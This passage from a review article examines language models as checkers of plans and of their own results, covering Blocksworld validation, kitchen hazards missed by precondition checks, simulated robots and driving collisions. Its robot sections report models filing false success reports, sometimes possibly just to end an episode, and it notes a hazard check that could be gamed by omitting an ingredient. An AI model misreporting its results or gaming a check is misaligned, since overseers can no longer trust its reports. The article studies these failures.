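| 4 | Put A on B | Met | Hand empty; A and C are clear |
| 5 | Pick up B | Not met, because A is on B | The plan has failed |
| 6 | Put B on C | | |

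The plan reads well. It frees A, then deals with the two halves of the goal in the order they are listed. Step 5 would have been possible at the start, and again after step 2, and it fails only because of step 4. Moving steps 5 and 6 ahead of steps 3 and 4 gives a valid plan with the same six actions. A judge therefore can't tell the valid plan from the invalid one just by checking which actions they contain. It has to work out the state before each action, which is called state tracking.

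VAL, the validator used in most of this research, checks a plan step by step. It accepts the plan only if every precondition and the goal hold, so the validator is sound.

### GPT-4 as a checker

In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023), GPT-4 wrote plans for 100 Blocksworld problems and checked them itself. When it rejected a plan, it explained why and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then checked the last plan for each problem with the plan validator VAL. GPT-4 had accepted 54 of the 55 valid plans and 38 of the 45 invalid ones, a false-positive rate of 84%.

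That figure probably overstates how often GPT-4 accepted an invalid plan on a single reading. The loop stopped as soon as GPT-4 accepted a plan, so the final plans are mostly ones it had just accepted. Problems took 3.48 rounds on average, so GPT-4 checked about 348 plans. The published count leaves out about 248 earlier plans, all of which GPT-4 had rejected. If those were all invalid, GPT-4 accepted only 38 of 293 invalid plans, or 13%. The rate per reading could therefore be anywhere between 13% and 84%.

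*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024), a follow-up from the same group, points to the lower part of that range. It compared GPT-4's verdicts with exact checks in four kinds of problem: Blocksworld, Mystery Blocksworld, graph colouring and the Game of 24. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules of Blocksworld but replaces the names with misleading words, so an action may be called "succumb" and a fact "pain". In graph colouring, the task is to colour a network's points so that no two connected points match. In the Game of 24, it is to make 24 from four given numbers using arithmetic.

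| Problem | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 64 of 345 (19%) | 24 of 155 (15%) |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 2 of 397 (0.5%) | 100 of 103 (97%) |
| Graph colouring | 25 of 382 (7%) | 113 of 118 (96%) |
| Game of 24 | 320 of 3,071 (10%) | 213 of 1,029 (21%) |

The Blocksworld row shows 88 mistakes, but the paper's reported accuracy of 71.8% on the same 500 verdicts implies 141. Even if all 53 missing mistakes were bad plans that the model accepted, the false-positive rate would be 34%, still far below 84%.

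If a model in a loop keeps writing invalid plans, and each one independently has a 19% chance of passing, at least one will pass within four rounds more than half the time and within 15 rounds about 95% of the time. The most relevant count for somebody running such a loop is from 2023, when 38 of the 92 plans that GPT-4 approved were invalid. When VAL checked the plans, 88 of the 100 problems ended with a valid plan, compared with 55 when GPT-4 checked them.

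In Mystery Blocksworld and graph colouring the error ran the other way, and GPT-4 rejected nearly everything. Its accuracy in Mystery Blocksworld, 79.6%, looks respectable until we notice that a judge who rejected every plan unread would have scored 79.4%. In graph colouring that judge would have beaten GPT-4, by 76.4% to 72.4%. The change of names would make no difference to VAL, so GPT-4's verdicts on ordinary Blocksworld must have depended partly on the familiar words. (Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, find that model-based checkers lean towards accepting, with some exceptions that reject too much.)

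### Checking every action

The 2023 instructions to GPT-4 did not specify how to check a plan. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, told the model to check each action as in the block table above, by looking up the preconditions, comparing them with the current state, and writing out the state that followed. The models dated from October 2024. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share of valid plans for problems with three to five blocks rose from 49.8% to 85.5%, and to 89.3% when five separate checks voted. With VAL as the checker, the share was 91.5%, so the model's own checking with voting achieved about 95% of the improvement possible with a perfect checker.

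The same team then took the instructions apart, removing one piece after another, on 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks.

| Instructions to the checker | First plan valid | Final plan valid | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 55.7% | 79.5% | 6,100 |
| Without the rules of Blocksworld | 56.0% | 74.4% | 5,800 |
| Also without the three-part procedure | 55.2% | 64.0% | 4,100 |
| Also without "verify each action" | 56.1% | 57.5% | 3,400 |

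The last version still asked the model to reason step by step about the plan, but it lost almost all the benefit. Each round takes two calls, one to write a plan and one to check it, so 3,400 calls for 1,000 problems average 1.7 rounds per problem. With so few rounds and 44% of the first plans invalid, the checker must have approved many invalid plans straight away, which may explain the loss. Even with the complete instructions, the checker's most common error was accepting invalid plans, and it very rarely rejected valid ones.

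### Reasoning models as checkers

Since late 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length before answering, and these models may check each action without being told to. Early ones were only moderately better. On the multiple-choice questions of *ACPBench* (2024), GPT-4o's lowest score was 52.5%, for deciding whether plans were valid. The lowest score on any task for o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, was 63.08%.

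Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the air-attack study, used a harder version of the test in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. It gives no answer options, so the model has to read a plan and name the first action that can't be carried out. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-12B each scored 93.1%, or 121 of 130 plans. Neither is a large model, and the study left out the strongest commercial ones.

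That score doesn't imply a false-positive rate of 7%, because asking where a plan fails reveals that it does fail. GPT-4 was not given that hint in 2023. Still, a model that can usually find the faulty step seems unlikely to approve four out of five bad plans.

The same models did much worse when they had to consider more than one plan. Qwen3.5-27B was right 56.9% of the time when asked to name a fact that could never become true, or to confirm that there was none, but only 6.9% of the time when the question was about an action that could never become possible. Checking a given plan means examining one state at a time, whereas these questions concern every state that any plan could reach. A model may therefore be good at finding the broken step in a plan but still judge poorly whether the goal can be reached.

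In another approach, the language model translates the plan into a formal description, and a program checks it. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), GPT-5 reached 95.89% accuracy this way and GPT-4o about 52%. These scores largely measure how well the models translate, and some of GPT-5's translations passed the program's check without fully matching what the plan meant. Translation can also lower scores. When Huang, Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B write a program to find the faulty step, its score fell from 93.1% to 55.4%, and Gemma's fell to 28.5%. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, most of the PDDL that language models wrote for one benchmark was grammatical, but only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025) trains models to reason through the logic of each step but still relies on VAL for the check.

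Newer models also depend less on familiar words. GPT-4 solved 4% of Mystery Blocksworld problems at the first attempt. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of a similar set and GPT-5.4 solved 33%. The plans were marked by another language model, GPT-5-mini, which was given the correct answers. When it marked GPT-5.4's plans for seven kinds of task three times, the success rate for one kind varied by 12 percentage points, so a single verdict from such a judge may be partly due to chance.

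The 84% from 2023 comes from one model with a loose prompt, in a loop that collected the plans it had accepted. It is a poor guide to how a reasoning model that checks every action would perform. The later results can't directly replace it, because they measure whether the model can locate a known fault, translate a plan or improve one over several rounds.

### The contaminated chopping board

Checking preconditions helps only if they cover everything that can go wrong. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, June 2026) presents a simulated kitchen where the preconditions often leave out things that can go wrong. The kitchen has 77 actions and 262 objects, which can combine in about 46,800 sensible ways. The 100 tasks come from recipes on wikiHow and Instructables and involve 26.6 actions on average. A language model receives the list of objects and actions, with every precondition and effect, and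 writes the whole plan in advance. A program then executes the plan and tracks each object's location and condition.

The study classifies failures by when they become apparent. An immediate failure breaks a precondition, as when the plan says to chop an onion but the agent isn't holding a knife. A latent failure breaks no precondition, so it isn't detected when it happens. Some latent failures can be fixed later, as when a cook forgets the salt and adds it afterwards. Others are irreversible, as when raw chicken contaminates a salad with bacteria.

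The study's main example is a plan for chicken with a salad.

| Action | Preconditions | What the program records |
|---|---|---|
| Slice the raw chicken on the board | Met | The board is contaminated |
| Cook the chicken | Met | The chicken is safe; the board is still contaminated |
| Slice the vegetables on the same board | Met | The vegetables are contaminated |
| Serve the salad | Met | The final inspection finds contaminated food |

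Every action succeeds and seems like ordinary cooking. The plan is dangerous because the first action leaves the board contaminated and no later precondition covers this. If slicing had required a clean board, the plan would have failed at the third step. Without such a rule, and with a goal that requires only that the meal is served, a validator like VAL would accept the plan. The SIMMER program catches the mistake because it tracks how contamination spreads from object to object and checks the kitchen at the end for contaminated, uncooked or unwashed food and for appliances left on.

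As with the blocks, the order of the actions matters. The same four actions produce a safe meal if the cook slices clean vegetables first. Contamination can be reversed in some dishes, because the program doesn't count it if the food is cooked before it is served. Contaminated vegetables could still be used safely in a soup, but not in a salad.

### Flaws in six models' plans

Lu and colleagues tested six models in March 2026. The first four columns give the number of plans, out of 100, with at least one failure of each kind.

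| Model | Any failure | Immediate | Latent | Irreversible | Failures per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87 | 74 | 56 | 24 | 2.86 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83 | 66 | 32 | 20 | 2.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89 | 85 | 29 | 28 | 3.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 99 | 52 | 45 | 6.53 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99 | 96 | 48 | 36 | 6.54 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99 | 99 | 46 | 34 | 6.15 |

Even the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote only 17 plans without a failure. The most common immediate failures came from ignoring the agent's physical limits, especially that it can hold only one thing at a time, which is the empty-hand rule from Blocksworld. Most latent failures involved contamination spreading by contact. Others came from breaking rules not stated in recipes, such as washing dirty eggs before cracking them, or from ending the plan when the food was ready but the oven was still on.

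Immediate failures were a poor guide to latent ones. Of the six models, GPT-5.4 had the fewest immediate failures per plan (1.75), but more of its plans had latent failures than any other model's. A developer who saw only the error messages, which report immediate failures, would have rated it the most careful.

SIMMER measures flaws in plans and the effect of reviewing them. It doesn't measure stated confidence, because no model had to give a verdict or a probability for its plan. GPT-5.4 wrote 13 clean plans out of 100, which would show overconfidence only if it had predicted more.

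The published pseudocode for the final inspection checks for hazards but not whether the dish was finished, so a model could lower its hazard count by leaving out a risky ingredient.

### A second look at the text

In the review test, each model got its draft back with a checklist and wrote a corrected version, without any feedback from the simulator. The checklist included whether the agent grabs something while its hands are full, whether it washes its hands after touching raw meat, and whether the stove is off at the end. The table shows the number of plans with latent and irreversible failures before and after this review, and with a different method that makes the model track the state while it writes.

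| Model | Latent: draft | Latent: after review | Latent: state tracking | Irreversible: draft | Irreversible: after review | Irreversible: state tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56 | 14 | 17 | 24 | 14 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32 | 29 | 24 | 20 | 24 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 | 16 | 20 | 28 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52 | 46 | 43 | 45 | 45 | 43 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48 | 42 | 35 | 36 | 40 | 30 |
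| Qwen 3.5 27B | 46 | 39 | 37 | 34 | 39 | 37 |

GPT-5.4 improved the most, from 56 plans with latent failures to 14 after the review. Plans with only reversible failures, such as a stove left on, fell from 32 to none, while plans with irreversible failures fell from 24 to 14. The review did find real hazards in the text, but it followed a list of what to look for and might well have missed hazards that weren't on it.

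The review did little for the other models except Claude. The number of plans with irreversible failures stayed at 45 for Llama and rose by four or five for Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen. Changes that small could be chance, but there is no sign that the review helped with the failures that matter most. Lu and colleagues suggest that weaker models lack the reasoning ability to criticise their own plans reliably.

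The study doesn't report how many flawed drafts each model left unchanged, which would have given something close to a false-positive rate. However, 65 of GPT-5.4's 100 reviewed plans still contained a failure.

### Writing down the state before each action

The state-tracking method, which the paper calls counterfactual foresight simulation, moves the check into the writing of the plan. Before it commits to an action, the model has to go through these questions:

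- What is the agent holding, where is it, and which containers are open and appliances on?
- Do the action's preconditions hold in that state?
- What will the action change, and does that leave the next action possible?
- Does it create a hidden hazard, such as raw meat and vegetables on one board?

If any answer is bad, the model changes the action before going on. At the end it also checks that everything is in a safe state.

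In one of GPT-5.4's ordinary plans, the agent handles raw bacon, then picks up bread with unwashed hands, and later leaves the stove on. In its plan with the new prompt, the agent handles the bread before the bacon and turns the stove off before serving. Over all 100 tasks, GPT-5.4's failures per plan fell from 2.86 to 0.81, and the number of its plans with no failures rose from 13 to 54. For Claude Opus 4.6, that number rose from 11 to 52.

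Lu and colleagues conclude that state tracking works much better than reviewing the plan afterwards. Their results support this for immediate failures in the two strongest models. With state tracking, 38 of GPT-5.4's plans had an immediate failure, compared with 63 after a review. The two methods did about equally well on latent failures. GPT-5.4 had 17 plans with latent failures under state tracking and 14 after a review, and Claude had 20 and 16, differences that could easily be due to chance.

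The comparison also wasn't entirely fair. According to an appendix, GPT-5.4 ran with low reasoning effort in the basic test and high effort with the new prompt, and Claude's extended thinking was on only with the new prompt. Some of their improvement may come from more thinking. The appendix lists no change in settings for DeepSeek V3.2, which makes it a cleaner test of the prompt. Its failures per plan fell from 6.54 to 2.89, and its plans with latent failures fell from 48 to 35, so the prompt seems to help. The effect was small for Llama and Qwen, which ran with thinking off throughout.

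Lu and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 parts of the prompt separately. These are failures per plan.

| Kind of failure | Basic prompt | With state tracking | With safety checks | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 1.75 | 0.69 | 1.57 | 0.47 |
| Latent | 1.11 | 1.13 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Irreversible | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

State tracking alone cut immediate failures by 61% but did not reduce latent ones, probably because of the prompt's wording. Its questions about the state cover hands, locations, containers and appliances, while contamination comes up only under hazards. A model can therefore correctly record where the chopping board is without noting what is on it. Written state tracking seems to help only with facts that the prompt's state questions cover.

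The simulator's feedback during planning also left out latent failures. In a further test, GPT-5.4 planned one action at a time and received feedback from the program after each. With ReAct, a common method of this kind, immediate failures fell to 0.06 per plan, but latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98, and only 10 plans were clean, three fewer than with no feedback. The program reported broken preconditions as they happened but reported contamination only at the final inspection. Each repair also added actions to the plan, which created more chances to touch the bread after the bacon.

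## Household robots in simulation: believed and actual success

In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) asked models whether their plans had worked, which the SIMMER kitchen study did not do. A language model controls a robot arm on a moving base in a simulated flat. When the model considers a task finished, it files a report that includes a status of success or failure. The researchers call this status the believed success and compare it with where the objects actually are in the simulator.

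The model gives this verdict after the run, when it has seen the result of every action. This should make the question much easier than judging a plan in advance.

### Swapping a mug and a cube

The robot first had to put a mug, a box and a cube into a cupboard with three shelves. If that worked, it had to swap the mug and the cube. It could hold only one object at a time, so the swap required a temporary place for the other. The objects and the robot always started in the same positions.

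| Model | Shelving runs | Shelving success | Swapping runs | Swapping success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 100% | 81 | 44.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 18 | 100% | 16 | 100% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 400 | 80% | 320 | 66.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 311 | 100% | 306 | 75.5% |

Shaji and colleagues present the comparison as confusion matrices, which count how often each verdict went with each outcome. DeepSeek V3.1 reported success in every run. On the swapping task, 231 of these reports were correct and about 75 were false. The gap between believed and actual success is 24.5 percentage points, and the false-positive rate is 100%. Because the reports never vary, their AUROC is 0.5.

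GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 Coder also overestimated their success, though they didn't label every attempt a success. They weren't necessarily less overconfident than DeepSeek. GPT-4.1 failed 45 swaps, and if it labelled all its successful swaps correctly, labelling 20 of the failures as successes would be enough to make its gap between believed and actual success slightly larger than DeepSeek's.

Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded all 16 times, so the experiment couldn't test whether it would have detected a failure. This result is also compatible with a true failure rate as high as 17%.

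The simulation makes the physical side of the task easy. PyBullet, the physics engine, computes the arm's movement, but the robot has no working gripper, so an object sticks to the arm once the arm is close enough. The model doesn't have to interpret camera images either, because it receives a description in words of which objects are nearby. After each action, it also receives a message that the action succeeded or a reason why it didn't. Failed grasps and misread images therefore can't explain the false reports. The more likely causes are errors in keeping track of the task, similar to GPT-4's errors in Blocksworld.

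The researchers also counted a failure when a model refused a task ten times in a row, which happened because the model judged the task finished before starting it. They don't report the number of refusals, so readers can't separate bad plans from plans the robot never carried out in the swapping results.

DeepSeek and Qwen ran in compressed form, which can make a model worse. DeepSeek's weights were stored at about two bits each and Qwen's at about four. The 100% false-positive rate was measured on a heavily compressed model, on one task with one starting layout, and the full model might do better.

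### When the robot remembers a success that never happened

The final report also goes into the robot's long-term memory. Before a new task, the model can search this memory for similar tasks and read what it did last time. The memory stores the model's own verdict, with no check against the simulator. If the robot leaves the cube in the wrong place and reports success, a later search returns the failed method labelled as a success, and the model may copy it.

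If the runs were independent and failed at DeepSeek's rate, three stored reports of swaps would include at least one false success about 57% of the time.

Shaji and colleagues conjecture that false memories explain why Qwen3 Coder did slightly worse at swapping as its memory filled up, but their other results give this little support. DeepSeek labelled every failure a success, yet its success rate rose slightly with more memories. The researchers call the overall effect of memory on success inconclusive, although memory did reduce the number of actions the models used. The conjecture could be tested by running the same robot with memories that record the simulator's result instead of the model's judgement. The researchers propose a similar remedy, an outside check on each report before the robot stores it.

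### Reports based on camera images

A robot in a real home wouldn't usually get a reliable message after every action. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) removed these messages. Their models moved through simulated houses with only a first-person camera view, on tasks ranging from finding an object to clearing obstacles. The models had to end each of 1,000 episodes with a report, and a program checked it against the true state of the house. Results are given as percentages of all episodes.

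| Model | Goal met at the end | Goal met and correctly reported | False report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.7% | 37.8% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 69.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4 made no mistakes in the swapping task, but in the household simulation its false reports outnumbered its correct ones by more than three to one. The tasks differ in many ways, so the loss of text feedback can't be the only cause, but a model's accuracy as a judge in one simulator doesn't carry over to another.

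Across the ten models that the researchers analysed most closely, between 65% and 88% of false success reports came when the robot had made no progress, meaning it had neither got closer to the target nor changed anything relevant. Chen and colleagues point out that the model may have misjudged the scene, or may have reported success just to end the episode. In the second case, the report is a poor measure of confidence. Some models made the opposite mistake. InternVL3.5-38B met the goal in 399 episodes, but in 201 of them it never reported success and carried on until it ran out of steps.

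The researchers then told the models when an object was out of reach or the path was blocked. Gemini's false reports fell by 9.2 points and its correctly reported successes rose by 13.0. Claude's false reports fell by 23.0 points, but its correctly reported successes rose by only 0.9. Claude spent longer on each episode and ran out of steps more often.

Newer models seem to judge their own work better. In *CodeActionBench*, Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had models write programs for a two-armed robot in a physics simulator, look at the results through cameras, and revise the programs. The models had three attempts at each of 25 tasks, and a hidden program checked the outcome. Claude Opus 5 appears twice because the researchers ran it with two different harnesses, which are programs that connect a model to the robot.

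| System | Successes in 75 attempts | Failed attempts with a verdict | False claims of success among these | Success claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 55 | 17 | 3 (18%) | 54 of 57 (95%) |
| Claude Opus 5, reference harness | 37 | 27 | 13 (48%) | 36 of 49 (73%) |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 34 | 23 | 11 (48%) | 30 of 41 (73%) |

The last three columns leave out attempts that hit a time or action limit before the model gave a verdict. In the remaining attempts, Astra reported success in 79% and succeeded in 76%, so it was hardly overconfident on average. Opus 5 with the reference harness reported success in 78% and succeeded in 57%.

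Astra's false-positive rate is based on only 17 failures. The data are consistent with a true rate between about 4% and 43%, and the three attempts at each task used the same scene, which weakens the evidence further. Even so, DeepSeek's pattern of always reporting success seems unrepresentative of the best current systems.

### A good plan and a slippery grip

The errors so far have been about what happened. When a judge reads a plan in advance, the plan may also leave out much of what decides the outcome. Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, gives a simple example in which a simulated arm has to pick up a red block and put it down in a marked zone. The plan is to move above the block, move down, grip, lift, move to the zone and release. A language model, Llama-3, wrote this plan in half of the runs, and a fixed script wrote it in the other half, using the block's exact position.

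Joy then introduced faults. The planner might get positions half a second old, the block might slip from the grip during the lift, or the control software might shift each target out of the arm's reach. Each run with the language model had a matching scripted run with the same random seed and fault.

| Condition | Runs per planner | Successes with language model | Successes with script |
|---|---|---|---|
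| No fault | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Old positions | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Slipping grip | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Targets shifted out of reach | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Old positions and slipping grip | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 60 | 33 | 33 |

The two planners succeeded and failed on the same runs. The plan worked every time with a sound grip, but only once in five runs at the highest slip setting. The steps of the plan stay the same as the grip gets worse, so a judge who reads only those steps has no reason to change the score. A 95% estimate of success would be about right for a good gripper but, based on those five runs, 75 points too high for the worst one. Better reasoning about the plan wouldn't fix this, because the judge would still need a measurement of how often the gripper slips.

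A plan can also look riskier in text than it is. All 15 runs succeeded even though the robot worked from out-of-date positions, because the block had moved only 2.5 centimetres and the gripper opens to 8.

The overall success rate of 55% is weak evidence about robots, because it depends on how many runs Joy assigned to each fault. The slip probabilities are also uncertain, because the paper lists them as roughly 27%, 53% and 87%, but its formula gives 38%, 66% and 95%. The nine slips in 15 runs fit either set.

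Joy goes further and concludes that the language model has no reasoning deficit under physical faults. The experiment is too easy to show that. Both planners had one short task that they always completed without faults, the shared seeds made the grip slip in the same runs, and no plan could have survived the shifted targets. Repeated runs with shifted targets also ended with the block in exactly the same place, so those 15 runs amount to about three different ones. (In 15 further pairs Joy corrupted the planner's written output. The language model failed all of them and the script none, but only because the script doesn't pass its plan along as text.)

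The two planners also differed in safety where their success counts matched. When the targets shifted out of reach, both scored 0 out of 15, but the simulator recorded safety violations with the language model's plans at all three fault levels and with the script's plans only at the highest. *SENTINEL* (2025), a framework for testing household robots, checks the safety of the written plan and then separately checks the trajectories that follow from it.

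Even a log of completed actions can overstate success. In one test in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), a simulated body had to find a seat and sit down. Gemini 4 Argon found the target in seven of eight episodes, and in seven it came within 20 centimetres and gave the command to sit, but it never sat down. A judge reading the action log would probably have passed most of those episodes.

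### Language models in place of the simulator

Running plans in a physics engine takes work, and some benchmarks have a language model work out the result instead. Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *RoboBench*, call their version a world simulator. The evaluating model gets a photograph of the scene, the plan, a reference plan, and a chart drawn up by people of which steps depend on which. It lists the changes that the task requires, such as an open drawer or an apple on a plate. Then it goes through the plan action by action, checks whether each action is possible, updates its description of the scene and ticks off the changes achieved. The final score is

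score = (N + C) / 20

where N is the share of reference actions that the plan contains and C is the share of required changes that it achieves, each on a scale from 0 to 10.

This is still a textual judgement by the definitions used here, since nothing moves. It resembles the state tracking that helped language models check block-stacking plans, but the rules in block stacking were complete and exact. A photograph doesn't show how heavy a drawer is or how often a gripper drops an apple. The method also produces only one imagined run, with no estimate of how often the plan would fail.

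Luo and colleagues compared the scores with human judgements and found a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.73 for a language model that scored the plans without this procedure. The human judges also had to predict whether a plan would work without seeing it run. Four evaluating models agreed closely with one another, but models that missed the same flaws would also agree.

The paper compares RoboBench scores for perception, choosing where to grasp or move, and analysing failures with success in two robot simulators, CALVIN and LIBERO. Across eight models, for instance, skill at recognising objects had a correlation of 0.88 with performance on CALVIN. The paper does not make this comparison for the planning scores, so the part of the benchmark that replaces a simulator has not been tested against one.

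GPT-5.4's results on long plans are a further reason for doubt, since it scored 70.91 when it could see the scene and 73.74 when it couldn't. If the score measured whether a plan would work in a particular room, seeing the room should normally raise it. The score may partly reward plans that resemble the reference plan, which a model can often guess from the instruction.

Gaboardi dos Santos, Khadraoui and colleagues (2026), in *ALRM*, also did most of their evaluation without simulating physics. Their models write commands for a robot arm, and any movement counts as successful if its parameters have the right format. Three language models then compare the commands with a reference solution and give 2 for a complete solution, 1 for a partial one and 0 for none. The researchers ran the reference solutions in Gazebo, a physics simulator, which shows that the tasks are possible but not whether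 the commands that earned a 2 would have worked.

The reported success rates are also average marks, with half credit for partial solutions. Claude 4.1 Opus has a success rate of 93.5% in its better mode, but the judges gave it full marks on 47 of 54 tasks, or 87%. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a success rate of 73.1% in its weaker mode, but got full marks on 46% of tasks. Someone who read the success rates as chances of completing the task would be overconfident even before considering failures in execution.

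At least one team decided against using a language model to judge safety. *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents* (2025) reports that such judgements were unreliable in preliminary experiments. Working in the household simulator VirtualHome, the team instead used a program that links each action, and the final condition of each object, to kinds of harm.

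### Do better-looking plans succeed more often?

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) compared ratings of plans with task outcomes, a comparison that the substitute simulators lack. They used ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent reads descriptions of rooms and types commands. ALFWorld has no detailed physics, but it shows whether the agent completes a task. Two language models wrote and carried out plans for 134 tasks in five different ways. A third, Gemma-4-26B, rated the quality of each plan from 0 to 3 without seeing how it turned out.

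| Way of planning | DeepSeek-V4: quality | DeepSeek-V4: success | Qwen3.6: quality | Qwen3.6: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan, never revised | 2.75 | 55% | 2.44 | 56% |
| One step at a time, with revisions | 2.84 | 64% | 2.66 | 68% |
| Task split into subgoals | 2.72 | 85% | 2.82 | 74% |
| Several plans, all tried | 2.53 | 91% | 1.94 | 79% |
| Plan handed to a general-purpose agent | 2.84 | 48% | 2.76 | 54% |

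Planning methods whose plans got lower quality marks tended to succeed more often. Across the five methods, the rank correlation between quality marks and success is −0.82 for DeepSeek and −0.30 for Qwen. An agent that tries several plans and keeps the best result has more chances to succeed, but the judge marked only the plans, so the correlation doesn't show that worse plans work better.

A fairer test compares tasks within a single planning method. Oota and colleagues report 20 such correlations between believed and actual success, two for each combination of model and method. They range from −0.061 to 0.181 and average 0.03, and 11 are negative. With 134 tasks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.17 to be significant at the 5% level. One does, which is the number expected by chance in 20 tests.

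The fixed plans matter most here because the agent couldn't correct a bad one. Their four correlations between the judge's mark and task success are −0.031, −0.005, 0.045 and 0.095, so the mark was practically useless for predicting which tasks would succeed.

Part of the reason may be that the judge gave nearly everything a high mark. If the marks are whole numbers, an average of 2.75 means that at least three quarters of DeepSeek's fixed plans got full marks. Only 55% of the tasks succeeded, so at least a quarter of the plans with full marks must have failed. The marking was generous, but this doesn't prove overconfidence, because the marks weren't tied to success rates.

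The plans may also have been better than their results suggest. The agent had a limited number of steps, and DeepSeek finished its fixed plan in only 58.7% of tasks, close to its success rate. Some failures may therefore come from sensible plans that took too long to carry out. To predict these failures, the judge would have had to estimate how many commands each line of the plan would need, including any search for an object that wasn't where the plan assumed.

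## Driving manoeuvres judged from a description and tested in traffic simulation

On a road, half a second or a couple of metres can separate an ordinary manoeuvre from a crash, whereas a household robot can usually take a few extra seconds without harm. Written descriptions of manoeuvres often leave out these times and distances. Other drivers also react to what a car does, so the outcome depends partly on people who aren't following the plan.

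### Two lane changes in the same words

The sentence "The car signals and moves into the left lane, ahead of a faster car" describes both of the manoeuvres below. In each, the car changing lanes travels at 25 metres per second (90 km/h).

| | First lane change | Second lane change |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the car behind | 30 m/s | 35 m/s |
| Gap to the car behind | 30 m | 12 m |
| Time to collision | 6 s | 1.2 s |
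| Minimum distance if the driver behind brakes after 1 s | 22.5 m | 0 m (crash) |

Time to collision is how long two vehicles would take to touch if both kept their present speed and direction:

time to collision = gap / closing speed

The closing speeds are 5 and 10 m/s, which gives 30/5 = 6 seconds and 12/10 = 1.2 seconds.

Minimum distance is the smallest gap at any moment of the manoeuvre, and it depends on what the other driver does. Suppose the driver behind reacts after one second and then brakes at 5 m/s². In the first case, the gap shrinks by 5 metres before the braking starts and by another 2.5 before the speeds match. In the second, the gap shrinks from 12 metres to 2 before the braking starts, but the driver needs 10 metres to match speeds, so the cars hit at a relative speed of about 9 m/s. To avoid this, the driver would have to start braking within 0.2 seconds.

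As with the robot's slipping grip, the words alone don't show the difference in risk. To find it, the judge has to do simple arithmetic with the speeds and gaps.

### Collisions written out as text

Gao, Piccinini and colleagues (2025), in *From Words to Collisions*, tested how much the form of the description matters. They ran 6,000 recorded traffic scenes in CommonRoad, a two-dimensional driving simulator, with a planning program controlling one car. The car avoided collisions in more than 4,700 scenes and hit another road user in about 1,000. The researchers picked 100 scenes of each kind at random, turned them into text, and asked language models whether the car had collided.

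The text covered the whole run, so the models had to find a collision that had already happened rather than predict one. One version of the text listed the position, speed, heading and acceleration of every vehicle in map coordinates. The other described the scene from the car's viewpoint, giving distances ahead, behind and to each side, and stating, for example, that a vehicle was approaching from the front. These are the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, out of 100 scenes of each kind.

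| Instructions | Map coordinates: collisions found | Map coordinates: false alarms | Car's viewpoint: collisions found | Car's viewpoint: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1 | 0 | 54 | 0 |
| With definitions and danger thresholds | 2 | 0 | 66 | 8 |
| Also with step-by-step reasoning | 6 | 0 | 75 | 8 |
| Also with worked examples | 12 | 0 | 96 | 20 |

With the fullest instructions, GPT-4o found one collision and DeepSeek-V3 found two when the scenes were described in map coordinates. When the scenes were described from the car's viewpoint, they found 95 and 97. All three models date from 2024 and are long out of date, so these counts are mainly of historical interest, but the large effect of the format is still useful to know. Both descriptions came from the same records, but for the second, a program had already done part of the judging by doing the subtraction and noting which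 vehicles were getting closer.

The false alarms show up only because half the scenes had no collision. On a test set made up entirely of collisions, a judge that answered "collision" every time would score 100%. The even split also flatters the alarms. In the full set, safe runs outnumbered collisions by nearly five to one, and at the rates in the last row Gemini would raise about 960 correct alarms and 940 false ones. (Driving papers usually call false alarms false positives, but in the sense used for the pharmacy's routes, the false positives are the missed collisions.)

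A second task was closer to judging a plan in advance. Gemini received one second of movement data for the vehicles within 30 metres of the car and had to predict whether the scene would become dangerous. It identified 45 of 100 dangerous scenes when they were described in map coordinates and 84 when they were described from the car's viewpoint, with 1 and 18 false alarms respectively. The correct answers were calculated from time to collision and minimum distance, so Gao and colleagues didn't compare the models with methods that use those formulas. The test therefore can't show that a language model adds anything to the formulas.

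### Planned paths judged from a camera image

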